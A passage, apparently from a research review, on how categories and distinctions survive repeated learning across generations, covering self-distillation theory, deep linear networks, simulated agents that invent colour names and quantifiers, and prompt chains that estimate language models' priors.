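Here $s$ is how much the inputs vary in that direction, with $s = 1$ for an ordinary direction, and $\tau$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus one. With twice as many features as examples, $\tau = 1$. In that case, after ten fits, a direction with $s = 100$ keeps 91% of its signal, one with $s = 9$ keeps 35%, and an ordinary direction keeps 0.1%.

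Meanwhile, the error from noise in the first labels halves with each round. When the signal is strong, the noise fades much faster than the signal, so total error falls before it rises. Wu and colleagues call the two processes denoising and signal forgetting. They also found this U-shaped error curve with a deep image classifier on CIFAR-10 when the original labels were moderately noisy, and the improvement lasted longer when there was more noise.

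A penalty and a shortage of examples thus have similar effects on what survives, much as different bottlenecks did in the simulations of Carr and colleagues.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) explains repeated rounds of self-distillation in classification as label averaging. When examples of the same class resemble each other, a student's output for one example combines that example's own label, the average label of its class and an even spread over all classes. The example's own label counts for less after every round. If nine photographs of cats are labeled "cat" and a tenth is mislabeled "dog", averaging corrects the tenth. Averaging would also weaken an unusual label that was correct.

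### Stopping before the weak patterns start

In the results so far, strong patterns also shrink, but more slowly than weak ones. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that can drop weak patterns and leave strong ones almost unchanged.

The networks learn to produce a signal, such as a description, for each meaning. Each network starts from small random weights and trains for a fixed time that is too short for it to learn everything. Its outputs for all the meanings then become the training targets for the next network. In machine-learning terms, this is distillation with soft labels and early stopping. Every network sees every example, so the bottleneck is training time.

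The networks are linear (their outputs are weighted sums of their inputs), so researchers can follow each pattern separately. In an example that Jarvis and colleagues take from earlier work, a network learns the properties of two animals and two plants. One pattern is that all four grow. Another is that the animals move while the plants have roots. Weaker patterns distinguish the two animals from each other and the two plants from each other.

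Let $a_{G-1}$ be the strength of a pattern in the previous network's outputs, and $a_0$ its tiny strength in a new network before training. In a shallow network, which has a single layer of weights, the strength after training is

$$a_G = a_{G-1}\left(1-e^{-\delta t}\right) + a_0 e^{-\delta t},$$

where $t$ is the training time in suitable units and $\delta$ measures how strongly the pattern appears in the inputs. Apart from the negligible last term, each network keeps a fixed fraction of what its teacher had. Patterns that are equally strong in the inputs all fade at the same rate, however strongly they appear in the outputs.

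A deep linear network has at least two layers. It can represent only the same functions as a shallow one, but it learns them differently. Each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, and both start near zero. A pattern therefore grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. For two layers,

$$a_G = \frac{a_{G-1}}{1+\left(\dfrac{a_{G-1}}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2\delta a_{G-1}t}}.$$

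Importantly, $a_{G-1}$ now appears in the exponent. A student learns a pattern sooner if it is strong in the teacher's outputs, so it can finish learning a strong pattern before it has made much progress on a weaker one. If training stops in between, the weaker pattern is even weaker in the next student's targets, so that student takes even longer to start learning it.

The table shows the results of both equations for three patterns, with $\delta = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.001$. The shallow networks train for 2 units of time and the deep ones, which start more slowly, train for 10.

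| Network | Shallow: strong | Shallow: medium | Shallow: weak | Deep: strong | Deep: medium | Deep: weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Fifth | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shallow networks forget everything in proportion. Jarvis and colleagues compare this to a chain of Bayesian learners returning to its prior, with the small starting weights acting as the prior. The deep networks end up retaining only the strong pattern.

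### Regular signals without one label for everything

Dropping patterns trades expressivity for simplicity. Jarvis and colleagues measure the balance with the *rank-cardinality ratio*:

$$\text{RCR} = \frac{\text{number of independent patterns linking meanings and signals}}{\text{number of distinct meanings or signals, whichever is smaller}}.$$

Three yes-or-no features can distinguish eight objects. If each object has an unrelated name, a learner has to master eight patterns to produce eight signals, so the ratio of patterns to signals is 1. If each signal has one part for each feature, three patterns are enough, and the ratio is 3/8. With ten features, ten patterns are enough for 1,024 objects, and the ratio is about 0.01. Giving every object the same label leaves the ratio at 1, because one pattern then produces only one signal. A low ratio therefore requires signals that are both regular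 and expressive.

The datasets contain both kinds of signal. In the simulated dataset, each of eight objects has three features and a unique identifier. Each object's signal has two parts that describe two of the features and a third that is a unique name. The patterns for the two described features have a strength of 1.94 in the link between inputs and outputs. The pattern for the third feature, which only the names reflect, has a strength of 1.12, and the five remaining patterns, which make each name unique, have a strength of 0.87. Over ten generations, the deep networks lost the five weakest patterns and kept the others.

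Jarvis and colleagues proved that the patterns for described features are the strongest in every dataset of this type, so a long enough chain can remove all the others. In the example, the part of the signal that used to be a unique name then has the same value for any two objects that share both described features. The eight objects end up with four signals. The system is regular, but it no longer distinguishes objects by the third feature.

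The researchers proved that stopping a single network's training early doesn't always give the same result. Early stopping works only if there is a moment when the network has fully learned the patterns worth keeping but has not begun to learn the others, and no such moment exists when the patterns' strengths are close together. In the example with three patterns, a single network that has learned 99% of the strong pattern has already learned 20% of the medium one. Over several generations, the gap between the two widens until a network can learn the strong pattern without the medium one. *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reported that a chain can do better than a single network stopped at the best possible time.

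More layers make the separation sharper, up to a point. Unwanted patterns are easiest to avoid when learning starts as slowly as possible, which happens at a depth of about

$$1 - 2\ln a_0.$$

The optimum is about 15 layers for a starting strength of 0.001. It would be about 10 for 0.01 and 19 for 0.0001, so 15 is not a general recommendation for building networks.

The theorem about generations also assumes that someone has decided which patterns to keep and trains each network long enough to keep them. The training itself does not determine which patterns those are. In the example with three patterns, cutting the training time of the deep networks from 10 units to 5 would reduce even the strong pattern to 2% of its original strength by the sixth generation. With 10 units, the strong pattern still loses about two millionths of its strength per generation. By the same equation, it would last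 more than 20,000 generations but would eventually be lost.

Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- The networks are linear, while the networks in practical use are not.
- Each network labels every example for the next one, and the labels are exact numbers. There are no missing examples or randomly chosen words, as there are in human chains and in text from language models.
- The networks cannot invent signals. Any regular structure has to be present in the first dataset, so the theory explains how a chain could keep such structure but not where it comes from.
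- The chain simplifies the outputs but not the inputs. The networks continue to use each object's unique identifier, which is no help with an object they haven't seen. This problem shrinks as the number of objects grows.

The researchers contrast their result with model collapse, since their chain can settle on a structured system instead of getting steadily worse. But their networks never sample their outputs, so the theory omits one way a chain of language models can lose rare content.

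### What decides whether a distinction survives

Both theories predict that weak patterns disappear first, but they differ on what makes a pattern weak and what happens to the strong ones.

| | Self-distillation (Mobahi and colleagues) | Deep linear networks (Jarvis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What limits each student | A penalty on some functions | Training time |
| What a pattern's survival depends on | The inputs and the penalty | The inputs and the teacher's outputs |
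| Strong patterns | Shrink in every round | Stay almost intact if training is long enough |
| How a weak pattern fades | Steadily, if $c$ is constant | Slowly at first, then suddenly |
| End of a long chain | Zero | A few strong patterns, for a very long time |

Mobahi and colleagues also seem to disagree with Jarvis and colleagues about early stopping, but the two groups study different things. Mobahi and colleagues say that early stopping, unlike self-distillation, does not reduce the number of patterns. They use "early stopping" to mean a single fit with a larger permitted error, and their theory leaves out the order in which a network learns, which Jarvis and colleagues study.

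Because patterns fade in different ways, a short test can miss later losses. In the deep chain, the medium pattern keeps 88% of its original strength after one generation and 68% after two, but only 31% after three and 3% after four. Someone who checked only the first two students might conclude that the distinction would last.

Neither theory includes a term for how much a distinction matters to anyone. Strength depends partly on how common something is. Suppose a learner treats examples of the same type as alike and different types as unrelated. In Mobahi and colleagues' formula, the strength $d$ of each type is then its share of the training examples. With $c$ at 0.1, five fits reduce the output for a type that makes up 10% of the examples to 3% of its original value, and practically erase the output for a type that makes up 1%. Rare cases also fared badly in Dowman and colleagues' simulated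 languages.

A distinction can also be weak when both sides are common. Suppose two equally common kinds of mushroom look almost the same, with a similarity of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. One is poisonous and has the label 1, and the other is safe and has the label 0. The pattern they share has a strength of 0.99, while the difference between them has a strength of only 0.01. With $c$ at 0.1, the first model predicts 0.50 for the poisonous kind and 0.41 for the safe one. After five fits, the prediction is 0.31 for both. It still indicates that such mushrooms are fairly dangerous, but a person picking them could no longer use it to tell which kind is poisonous.

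Losing weak patterns improves predictions when those patterns are mostly noise, as in the favourable cases of Pareek and colleagues, but is harmful when they contain real exceptions. A learner that has only its teacher's outputs cannot tell which case it is in.

The equations suggest ways to protect a weak distinction. Mixing in the original labels preserves part of it indefinitely, and longer training gives a deep network time to learn it. In a deep linear network, exaggerating the distinction in the teacher's outputs would also help, because students learn stronger distinctions sooner. In self-distillation with a constant $c$, exaggeration would only give the distinction a larger starting value, and each round would still remove the same fraction of it. All these remedies require knowing which distinctions are worth protecting.

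For the same reason, a chain of such networks moves toward human categories only where the distinctions people care about are also strong in the data. This is plausible for a broad division such as animals and plants, which differ in many properties at once. It is much less likely for categories that people distinguish because of their consequences, such as an edible mushroom and a poisonous one that looks similar.

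## Simulated agents that invent and pass on categories

A network that only copies its teacher tends to lose distinctions that are weak in the data, even if they are useful. Communication could preserve some of these distinctions, because agents that have to tell each other which colour they mean do better if they keep the useful ones. Researchers have therefore simulated agents that learn from the previous generation, communicate with each other, or do both.

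### From past tenses to whole languages

In *Learning and morphological change* (1995), Mary Hare and Jeffrey Elman used one of the earliest chains of neural networks to model the history of the English past tense. They trained the first network on Old English verbs, whose past tenses followed many different patterns. They stopped before it had learned them all, then trained the next network on its output, including the errors. Verbs with the hardest patterns produced the most errors, and over successive networks they moved to more dominant patterns, much as they did in English.

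*Iterated Learning: A Framework for the Emergence of Language* (Smith, Kirby and Brighton, 2003) works out when a compositional language survives transmission better than a holistic one. In the model, each meaning has several features, each with several possible values. Learners of a holistic language can express a meaning only if they have heard its label, while learners of a compositional language can express it if they have heard all its parts. Learners stay silent or guess at random when they don't know a label, so that part of the language is lost.

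If a share $c$ of a compositional language gets through to the next learner and a share $h$ of a holistic one does, the relative stability of the compositional language is

$$\frac{c}{c+h}.$$

A value of 0.5 means that neither type has an advantage. The table applies this to the 27 pictures from the alien-language experiment, which varied in colour, shape and movement.

| Pictures the learner sees | Holistic language that survives | Compositional language that survives | Relative stability |
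|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 37% | 0.77 |
| 14 | 52% | Over 99.9% | 0.66 |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The compositional language loses its advantage when learners see every picture with its label. It would also have none if the pictures had a single feature with 27 values, because each part would then be a whole label. Compositional languages benefit from a narrow bottleneck only if learners perceive the world as having several features. Smith, Kirby and Brighton also ran simulations that started with holistic languages, and compositional ones were most likely to evolve when the bottleneck was narrow and learners perceived several features.

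The calculation assumes that learners make the best possible use of any regular parts. Neural networks may not, so the calculation doesn't show that they would find such a language by themselves.

### Learning first, then communicating

Ren, Guo and colleagues turned the process into an algorithm for neural networks in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020). Each generation consists of a speaker and a listener, which go through three phases:

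1. **Learning.** A new speaker with random weights trains on messages from the previous speaker. A new listener then learns from the new speaker by playing a game, in which the speaker describes an object and the listener tries to identify it. Only the listener's weights change.
2. **Interaction.** The two continue to play, and both now adjust their weights to earn a shared reward.
3. **Transmission.** The speaker produces messages for a sample of objects, and these become the training data for the next speaker.

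The learning phase favours languages that a new network can learn quickly, and the interaction phase penalises ambiguous ones. These are the same two pressures that shaped the languages of human participants. Ren and colleagues found that replacing the networks produced more structured languages than letting a single pair keep playing, and that the agents communicated better about objects they hadn't seen in training. Repeated learning from scratch might help partly because, according to the theory of deep linear networks, new networks learn the strongest patterns first.

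### Colour names with and without generations

Carlsson and colleagues used the algorithm to test whether learning and communication together lead to human-like colour names. Their speaker and listener are small networks with a single hidden layer of 25 units. The speaker receives a colour as three coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different colours look to people. It picks a name, and the listener guesses which of the 330 survey chips the speaker had in mind. If the guess is at a distance $d$ from the right colour, the reward is

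$$e^{-0.001\,d^2}.$$

Black and white are 100 units apart in this space. A guess earns a reward of 0.90 if it is 10 units from the right colour, 0.41 at 30 units, and 0.08 at 50 units.

The first speaker learned random names. A chain ended when complexity and accuracy had changed by less than 0.1 bits over ten generations, or after 250 generations. The researchers ran 100 chains at each vocabulary limit from 3 to 10 names, and another 100 chains with a limit of 100 names.

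The chains ended with highly efficient systems, whose median efficiency loss was 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the artificial systems built from random category centres. The complexity of every final system fell within the range of the surveyed languages, from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, even though agents with 100 names available could have made far more distinctions. The final systems also resembled human languages more closely than the artificial ones did. About 14% of the chains never stabilised, but excluding them didn't change these results.

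In a more demanding test, the researchers started chains from the 302 artificial systems that were efficient but unlike any surveyed language, meaning that their alignment with the most similar human language was below about 0.71. By the end, the average alignment had risen from 0.62 to 0.75. Efficiency hardly changed, with the median loss falling from 0.09 to 0.07. A general drive toward efficiency is unlikely to explain the change in alignment, because the systems had little efficiency left to gain.

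The agents even reproduced a case in which human languages differ from the most efficient system. Most of the chains that ended with three colour terms produced systems like those of real three-term languages, while a smaller group produced systems like the theoretical optimum. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that cultural evolution may reach the human solution more easily even though it is slightly less efficient. However, about 7% of the four-term systems had no clear human counterpart. In a preprint, Carlsson and colleagues describe a typical example, with separate terms for blue and green but no clear term for dark colours.

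The researchers then removed one part of the process at a time. Without communication, the chains tended to produce systems simpler than human ones, and about 6% ended with a single name for all colours. The systems were still quite efficient for their complexity, as in the chains of people who learned without communicating. Without new generations, a single pair of agents often developed systems more complex than any in the survey. The pairs could train for up to 250,000 rounds of updates, so too little training is unlikely to explain the difference.

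This is good evidence that combining learning and communication keeps complexity in the human range. The evidence that the combination also produces the most human-like categories is weaker, because Carlsson and colleagues reported similarity to human languages only for the chains that combined the two. They compared the other two conditions only on complexity and efficiency.

The networks invented their own names, but the reward also helps to make their categories human-like. It gives partial credit for guesses that are similar to the right colour, using a measure of similarity based on human vision. An agent that used one name for both yellow and purple would lose reward, because the listener would often guess a colour very far from the right one.

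### Agents that start with English

An AI model trained on human data can learn its categories from people instead of inventing them. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to human colour names when neural networks use them with each other. The networks first learned from about 12,400 one-word descriptions by English speakers. The speakers had described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out, and their choice of word depended on the other two colours. One shade, for example, was called *green* next to grey and blue but *sage* next to two other greens.

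A speaker network and a listener network then played the same game together without any more human labels. There was only one generation, so any further change came from communication.

The game made the networks communicate more accurately with each other but moved their words away from the human meanings. Zhang and colleagues measured this *semantic drift* as the distance between the average colour the networks used each word for and the average colour people used it for. In the networks that could see all three colours throughout, drift rose from about 20 units to 47. A human speaker had called one shade *mauve*, while one network called it *brown* before the game and *teal* afterwards.

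The categories also became scattered. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) measures this with *convexity*. A category is convex if every colour between two of its members also belongs to it. A category's score is the fraction it fills of the smallest convex region that contains it, so a solid ball of colours scores 1 and a category in two distant pieces scores much lower.

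They tested two possible remedies. In the first, the speaker played with 5 or 30 listeners in turn instead of one. In the second, called *upsampling*, they duplicated the examples of rare colour words in the human data until each word had at least 100 examples (moderate) or 200 (strong). The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs. *Informativeness* is higher when a speaker's words cover narrower ranges of colour.

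| Training | Different colour words | Convexity | Informativeness | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49 | 0.32 | 2.78 | – |
| Human data only | 14 | 0.60 | 3.18 | 10 |
| Then one listener | 32 | 0.24 | 2.62 | 40 |
| One listener, strong upsampling | 43 | 0.20 | 2.74 | 27 |
| 30 listeners | 22 | 0.31 | 2.38 | 49 |
| 30 listeners, moderate upsampling | 30 | 0.37 | 2.39 | 38 |
| 30 listeners, strong upsampling | 37 | 0.26 | 2.48 | 28 |

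Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners with moderate upsampling the most human-like combination overall, but this judgment depends on how much weight convexity gets. One listener with strong upsampling does worse only on convexity, while it comes closer to people in the number of words and in informativeness, and has less drift.

Categories were more compact when the speaker had more listeners, probably because private conventions were then harder to maintain. If the speaker uses *green* for both a patch of greens and a patch of purples, a regular partner will usually understand, since the three colours on offer rarely come from both patches. A new listener won't know this convention and will often choose wrongly. But the total amount of play was fixed, so a speaker with 30 listeners also had much less practice with each, which may be why its vocabulary was smaller.

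Adding listeners did not bring the words closer to their English meanings, even though each new listener had trained on the human data. Without upsampling, drift rose from 40 with one listener to 49 with 30. Upsampling reduced drift, but even the lowest value after the game, 27, was more than twice that of networks trained only on human data. Categories can evidently be compact but centred on colours that do not match the English words.

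Convexity is also a poor measure of human-likeness by itself. The networks trained only on human data scored almost twice as high as people, partly because they used so few words. Carlsson and colleagues found that dividing colours by hue alone also gives highly convex categories, although human languages don't divide them that way. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, a November 2026 review, efficiency distinguishes real colour-naming systems from hypothetical variants better than convexity does, and adding convexity to efficiency helps little.

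Carlsson's agents became more human-like and Zhang's became less so, but generations may not explain the difference, because the games also differed. Zhang's listeners had to pick one of three colours and got no credit for choosing a similar one, so scattered categories hardly hurt their performance. Zhang and colleagues did not train new networks on the speaker's words, but leave that experiment to future work. Networks learn compact colour categories more easily than scattered ones, so new generations would probably make the categories more compact. There is less reason to expect them to restore the human meanings, which the new networks would never have seen.

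### Learning what "most" means

Researchers can take a measure of similarity between colours from human vision. They have no such measure for quantifiers, which are words such as *some*, *most* and *few*, but the meanings of quantifiers also follow a pattern across languages. If "most cats are asleep" is true, it remains true when another cat falls asleep. If "few cats are asleep" is true, it remains true when a cat wakes up. Linguists call such meanings *monotone*. "An even number of cats are asleep" is not monotone, because it switches between true and false whenever a cat falls asleep or wakes up. Linguists have proposed that in every language, all simple quantifiers are either monotone or combine two monotone meanings, as *exactly three* combines "at least three" with "at most three".

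*Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning* (Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2021) tested whether chains of neural networks would develop monotone meanings without communicating. If there are ten cats, each awake or asleep, there are 1,024 possible situations, and a quantifier's meaning is a list of the ones in which it is true. The first networks had random meanings, which are almost never close to monotone. Each later network learned from one network in the previous generation, which labelled between 200 and 1,024 situations by whether the quantifier was true in them. The chains ran for 300 generations.

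Monotone meanings became common, but only when the networks had a moderate amount of training. Networks with a lot of training copied their teachers so accurately that the meanings changed very slowly. Networks with little training mostly kept the random behaviour they started with, so no pattern emerged. Bayesian learners that prefer simple languages instead fall back on a simple language when they have few examples. A tighter bottleneck therefore makes a system simpler only if the learner's default is simple.

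About 79% of the perfectly monotone meanings worked more like names than like human quantifiers. Whether the sentence was true depended on a single object, as if the word meant "Tom is asleep" and ignored the other nine cats. Such a meaning counts as monotone because the sentence stays true whichever other cats fall asleep.

In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the objects before each learner saw them. A learner could no longer tell which cat was which, so only meanings based on how many cats were asleep could be passed on unchanged. Only 22 of these 2,048 meanings, about 1%, are monotone. The chains still ended with approximately monotone meanings. Some networks gave nearly the same answer in every situation, and others had a vague threshold, such as "more than about four".

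The thresholds tended to lie in the middle of the range, and none appeared at either extreme, so the chains never developed clear counterparts of *some* or *all*. Carcassi and colleagues suggest that extreme thresholds are hard to pass on because they depend on so few situations. *All* is true in only one of the 1,024 situations, which a learner might never see or fail to remember. Other researchers have argued that accurate communication favours extreme thresholds, so adding communication to these chains might produce counterparts of *some* and *all*.

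Learning alone led these networks to a property that human quantifiers share, but whether the result looked like a human quantifier depended on what the networks could observe. Networks that could identify individual cats learned names, while those that could only count them learned something closer to "many".

### What such simulations can explain

Two of the three researchers who ran the quantifier simulations also wrote the November 2026 review. They describe most of this work as "how-possibly" explanations. The simulations show that general pressures from learning and communication could produce a feature shared by human languages, so it need not be innate, but they don't show that human languages acquired it this way.

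Such an explanation is more convincing if people and networks learn the same things easily, and most of the evidence suggests that they do. Networks learn monotone quantifiers faster than non-monotone ones, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* cites a large 2026 experiment by Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik in which adults learned "at least 3" better than "an even number". Adults already know many monotone words, which could have helped them, but the advantage also held for participants who learned without consciously working out a rule and for those who had matched the new word to the wrong familiar one.

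The match does not extend to another property of quantifiers, *conservativity*. Whether "Every student passed" is true depends only on the students, not on who else passed. All simple quantifiers seem to work this way. Networks learned non-conservative quantifiers as easily as conservative ones. Adults found the non-conservative ones harder, but apparently only when the sentence made it clear that the new word was a quantifier. The review concludes that conservativity may come from how sentences are built rather than from which word meanings are easy to learn. If so, there is no reason to expect a chain of networks that learned isolated meanings to develop it.

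### Iterated learning as a way to train models

Machine-learning researchers have also used generations of learners to improve models unrelated to the history of language. They want models that can handle new combinations of familiar things, such as a green cube after training on green balls and red cubes. The usual method is to periodically replace part of a model with a new network trained briefly on the old one's outputs. Whatever the new network can learn quickly survives, which tends to be the more regular structure.

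Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues applied iterated learning to questions about pictures in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* (2021). One part of their model turns a question into a short program, such as "find the cubes, keep the green ones, count them", and another part runs the program on the picture. The researchers treated the programs as a language and repeatedly trained new program-writing networks on the output of earlier ones. The model became better at answering questions that combined familiar elements in new ways, with only a few human-written programs as examples.

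Programs are made of separate symbols, but most networks represent their inputs as continuous numbers, which are harder to pass on as a language. *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by dividing a network's internal representation into groups of numbers and making each group add up to 1, so that each group resembles a choice from a short list. Each new network first learns to reproduce choices sampled from the previous network's groups, then trains on the task itself. The method improved generalisation on images with known features, such as shape and colour, and on predicting molecular properties.

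Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to models that match pictures with captions in *Iterated Learning Improves Compositionality in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). Such models often fail to detect when a caption has the right words in the wrong relation, for example "a horse on a man" instead of "a man on a horse". The researchers treated the image network and the text network as two agents in a communication game and periodically reset the text network's weights. Because the image network had to work with a series of newly reset text networks, training favored representations that were easy to learn. Models trained this way did better than ordinary ones on tests with altered captions.

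These gains are evidence that the models generalise better, but not yet that their concepts are more human-like. People wrote the questions and captions and decided which answers were correct, so a model that passes the tests does handle some human distinctions better. But those distinctions came from the human data, and training over generations helped the model recombine them. The work on molecules had no everyday human categories to match. To test whether iterated training makes concepts more human-like, researchers would need to compare how a model groups things with how people group them, before and after the training, as Carlsson and colleagues did with colours.

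## Chains of prompts in large language models

Large language models may have picked up human preferences from the human writing in their training data. Researchers can look for these preferences with prompt chains, in which one model with fixed weights serves as every learner.

### Estimating a model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to estimate GPT-4's priors, the probabilities it assigns before it is given any data. In one task, GPT-4 predicted the age a man would reach, given his current age. If it answered 80, a computer picked a random age between 1 and 80, such as 33, and put it in a new prompt as the man's current age. GPT-4's new answer became the upper limit for the next random age, and the process continued for 12 rounds.

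This method relies on the proof that chains of samplers end at their prior, so it works only if GPT-4 is a sampler. The way the computer picks ages must also match the assumption behind GPT-4's answers about how one comes to meet a man of a given age. Asking a direct question would be simpler, but questions that call for speculation about sensitive matters or future events often produce refusals from models.

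Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains for each of several tasks that researchers had already given to chains of people. For lifespans, film takings, cake baking times and three other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. For the reigns of pharaohs, the rest of GPT-4's distribution differed from people's. People overestimate these reigns because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4 was more accurate.

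Zhu and Griffiths made most of these comparisons by eye, because the human results were available only as graphs, but they ran one numerical test on judgements about how strongly a protein affects a gene. They used the prior from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of this kind. When the protein switched genes on, the typical error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein switched genes off, the typical error was 0.27 with the prior from the chains and 0.26 with the other. The prior from the chains correlated better with GPT-4's answers in both cases, but it was hardly more accurate overall.

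### When a model does not sample

In another task, the prompt reported how many of ten coin flips were heads, and GPT-4 predicted the number of heads in the next 100. The computer then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate. After 12 rounds, most predictions were close to 0 or 100, a pattern much like the U-shaped prior that Reali and Griffiths had found in people learning names for objects.

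Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that the same pattern can appear even if the model does not expect coins to land the same way nearly every time, which would be an odd expectation. Suppose a model always predicts in proportion to what it has seen, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips might give 6 heads or 8, and the count keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10. The model then predicts 0 or 100, and the count stays the same in every later round.

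Such a model does not sample from a posterior, and its chain gives no information about its prior. Since the average number of heads stays the same from round to round, a chain that starts with 7 heads has a 70% chance of ending with all heads and a 30% chance of ending with none. A chain that starts from a fair coin has about a 60% chance of getting stuck at all heads or no heads within 12 rounds.

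Cui and Yu therefore propose a test that starts chains from different values. A chain of samplers ends at the same distribution wherever it starts, while the end of a proportional chain depends on its starting value. They ran the test on six models at a *temperature* of 1, a setting at which word choice is partly random.

| Model | Coin task: where the chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
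| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, as the proportional rule predicts |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Avoided all heads | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Around half heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads | No |

None of the six models produced a U-shape from every starting value. Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the original result could still reflect a real expectation, but it is no longer good evidence of one. For lifespans, all six models ended at similar distributions from every starting value, so Zhu and Griffiths' method is better supported there.

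However, a chain can pass the test without having found the prior. GPT-4o gave the same result from every start, but Cui and Yu attribute this to its tendency not to predict zero heads, which meant that chains could get stuck only at all heads. Maximisers can also pass. In the earlier example with two ways of naming circles, they ended up evenly split wherever they started, even though their prior for one of the ways was 0.8.

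*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) builds on the method. Its procedure, *large language Gibbs*, repeatedly resamples a model's judgements to make them consistent with each other. When OLMo 3 32B checked solutions to school mathematics problems, the procedure raised its accuracy from 60% to 81%, although a method without repeated resampling reached 80%. A gain in accuracy makes the procedure useful whether or not the chain ends at the model's prior.

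### Colour names from unlabelled numbers

Imel and Zaslavsky used prompt chains to study categories. They first asked 39 models to name the 330 survey colours in English. Each prompt gave a colour as red, green and blue values and listed 14 English colour terms to choose from.

Many of the models failed to produce any coherent system. The most successful were large, recent and instruction-tuned, which means developers had trained them further to follow instructions. Imel and Zaslavsky also tested versions of one model, OLMo 2 32B, saved at different points in its training. Its colour naming improved only slightly until the second stage of training, which included instruction data, and then jumped within 1,000 steps. The instruction-tuned version grouped colours more like Mayoruna, one of the languages in the World Color Survey, than like English.

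The next chains used four of the better models and copied the human colour experiment of Xu and colleagues. The models were Gemini 2.0 and three open models, whose weights anyone can download (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B). As in the human experiment, each chain had between two and six invented names, with six examples per name. The prompts called the three numbers "features" and never mentioned colour. They also included the model's ten most recent answers as a rough substitute for short-term memory. Without these answers, chains more often ended with one name for everything.

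With all four models, the random starting systems became more efficient and more similar to human languages. They came close to the Information Bottleneck (IB) limit after about four generations, roughly as fast as the human chains.

The models differed in how many distinctions they kept. Gemini's final systems covered the same range of complexity as human languages, while those of the other three models were mostly at the simple end of that range. In many chains with all four models, complexity rose at first as categories took shape and then slowly fell, so Gemini's systems might also have become simpler in longer chains.

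Imel and Zaslavsky also repeated a test from the human experiment, shifting every category along the hue dimension. The shift made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient and less like human languages. Imel and Zaslavsky report a significant drop only for Gemini, so there is less reason to think that the other models put their boundaries where people do.

They also ran chains with 14 names, the number in their English task, so each prompt needed 84 examples. Most of the models immediately reverted to simple systems. The researchers ran the same chains with a basic program that gives each colour the name of the most similar example. Gemini's systems were more efficient and more human-like than the program's, but the leading open models' systems were less human-like than the program's.

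This failure may have little to do with a preference for simplicity. Before each round of naming, the researchers checked whether a model could correctly name the examples in its prompt. With two to six names, all four models were right about 80% of the time or more. With 14 names, only Gemini reached that level, and only occasionally. A model that cannot use 84 examples will lose distinctions even without a preference for simplicity. Four smaller models did much worse even with two to six names. Of their 20 chains, 19 ended with one name covering all the colours, and the other ended with two names.

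Finally, Imel and Zaslavsky tested Gemini on circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line. Describing the circles with pairs of numbers worked poorly, so they used pictures. In a small sample of chains, the categories became more compact and depended on both size and angle. Imel and Zaslavsky consider this initial evidence that the model has a general tendency to form regular categories. It is weaker evidence that those categories are human-like, because people who named such circles in the experiment by Carr and colleagues ended up with stripes, which depend on size or angle but not both.

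### A preference learned from human text

The invented names and unlabelled numbers made it harder for the models to copy English, and a system with three names cannot reproduce one with 14 anyway. Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a more basic tendency toward efficient categories and are not merely imitating their training data.

The tendency may still come from human writing about colour. Web pages often give colours as red, green and blue values, sometimes next to their names, so a model could treat similar values as similar colours even when the prompt doesn't mention colour. When the researchers described colours in CIELAB coordinates, which are presumably rarer online, the same four models were much worse at naming them in English. The researchers then used only red, green and blue values in the chains. They suggest that Gemini had trouble with the circles as numbers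 for a similar reason, since probably no text online connects such pairs of numbers with anything visible.

The chains therefore show that some models have human-like expectations about colour, but not that a model would develop them without human data. The origin of these expectations may not matter for many practical purposes, because developers train language models on human text, but it matters a great deal if later models train on the output of earlier ones. In a prompt chain, every generation has the same human-trained weights, which can pull drifting responses back toward human categories. Retraining the weights in each generation can weaken or change that pull. Zhu and Griffiths note that prompt chains avoid model collapse because they involve no training. For the same reason, prompt chains cannot show how training would affect concepts.

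Developers have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, which ranged from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.0, and no one appears to have repeated the colour chains with newer ones. Newer models that make better use of long prompts might keep more distinctions, but it is unclear whether their categories would also be more human-like.

### Small biases that grow

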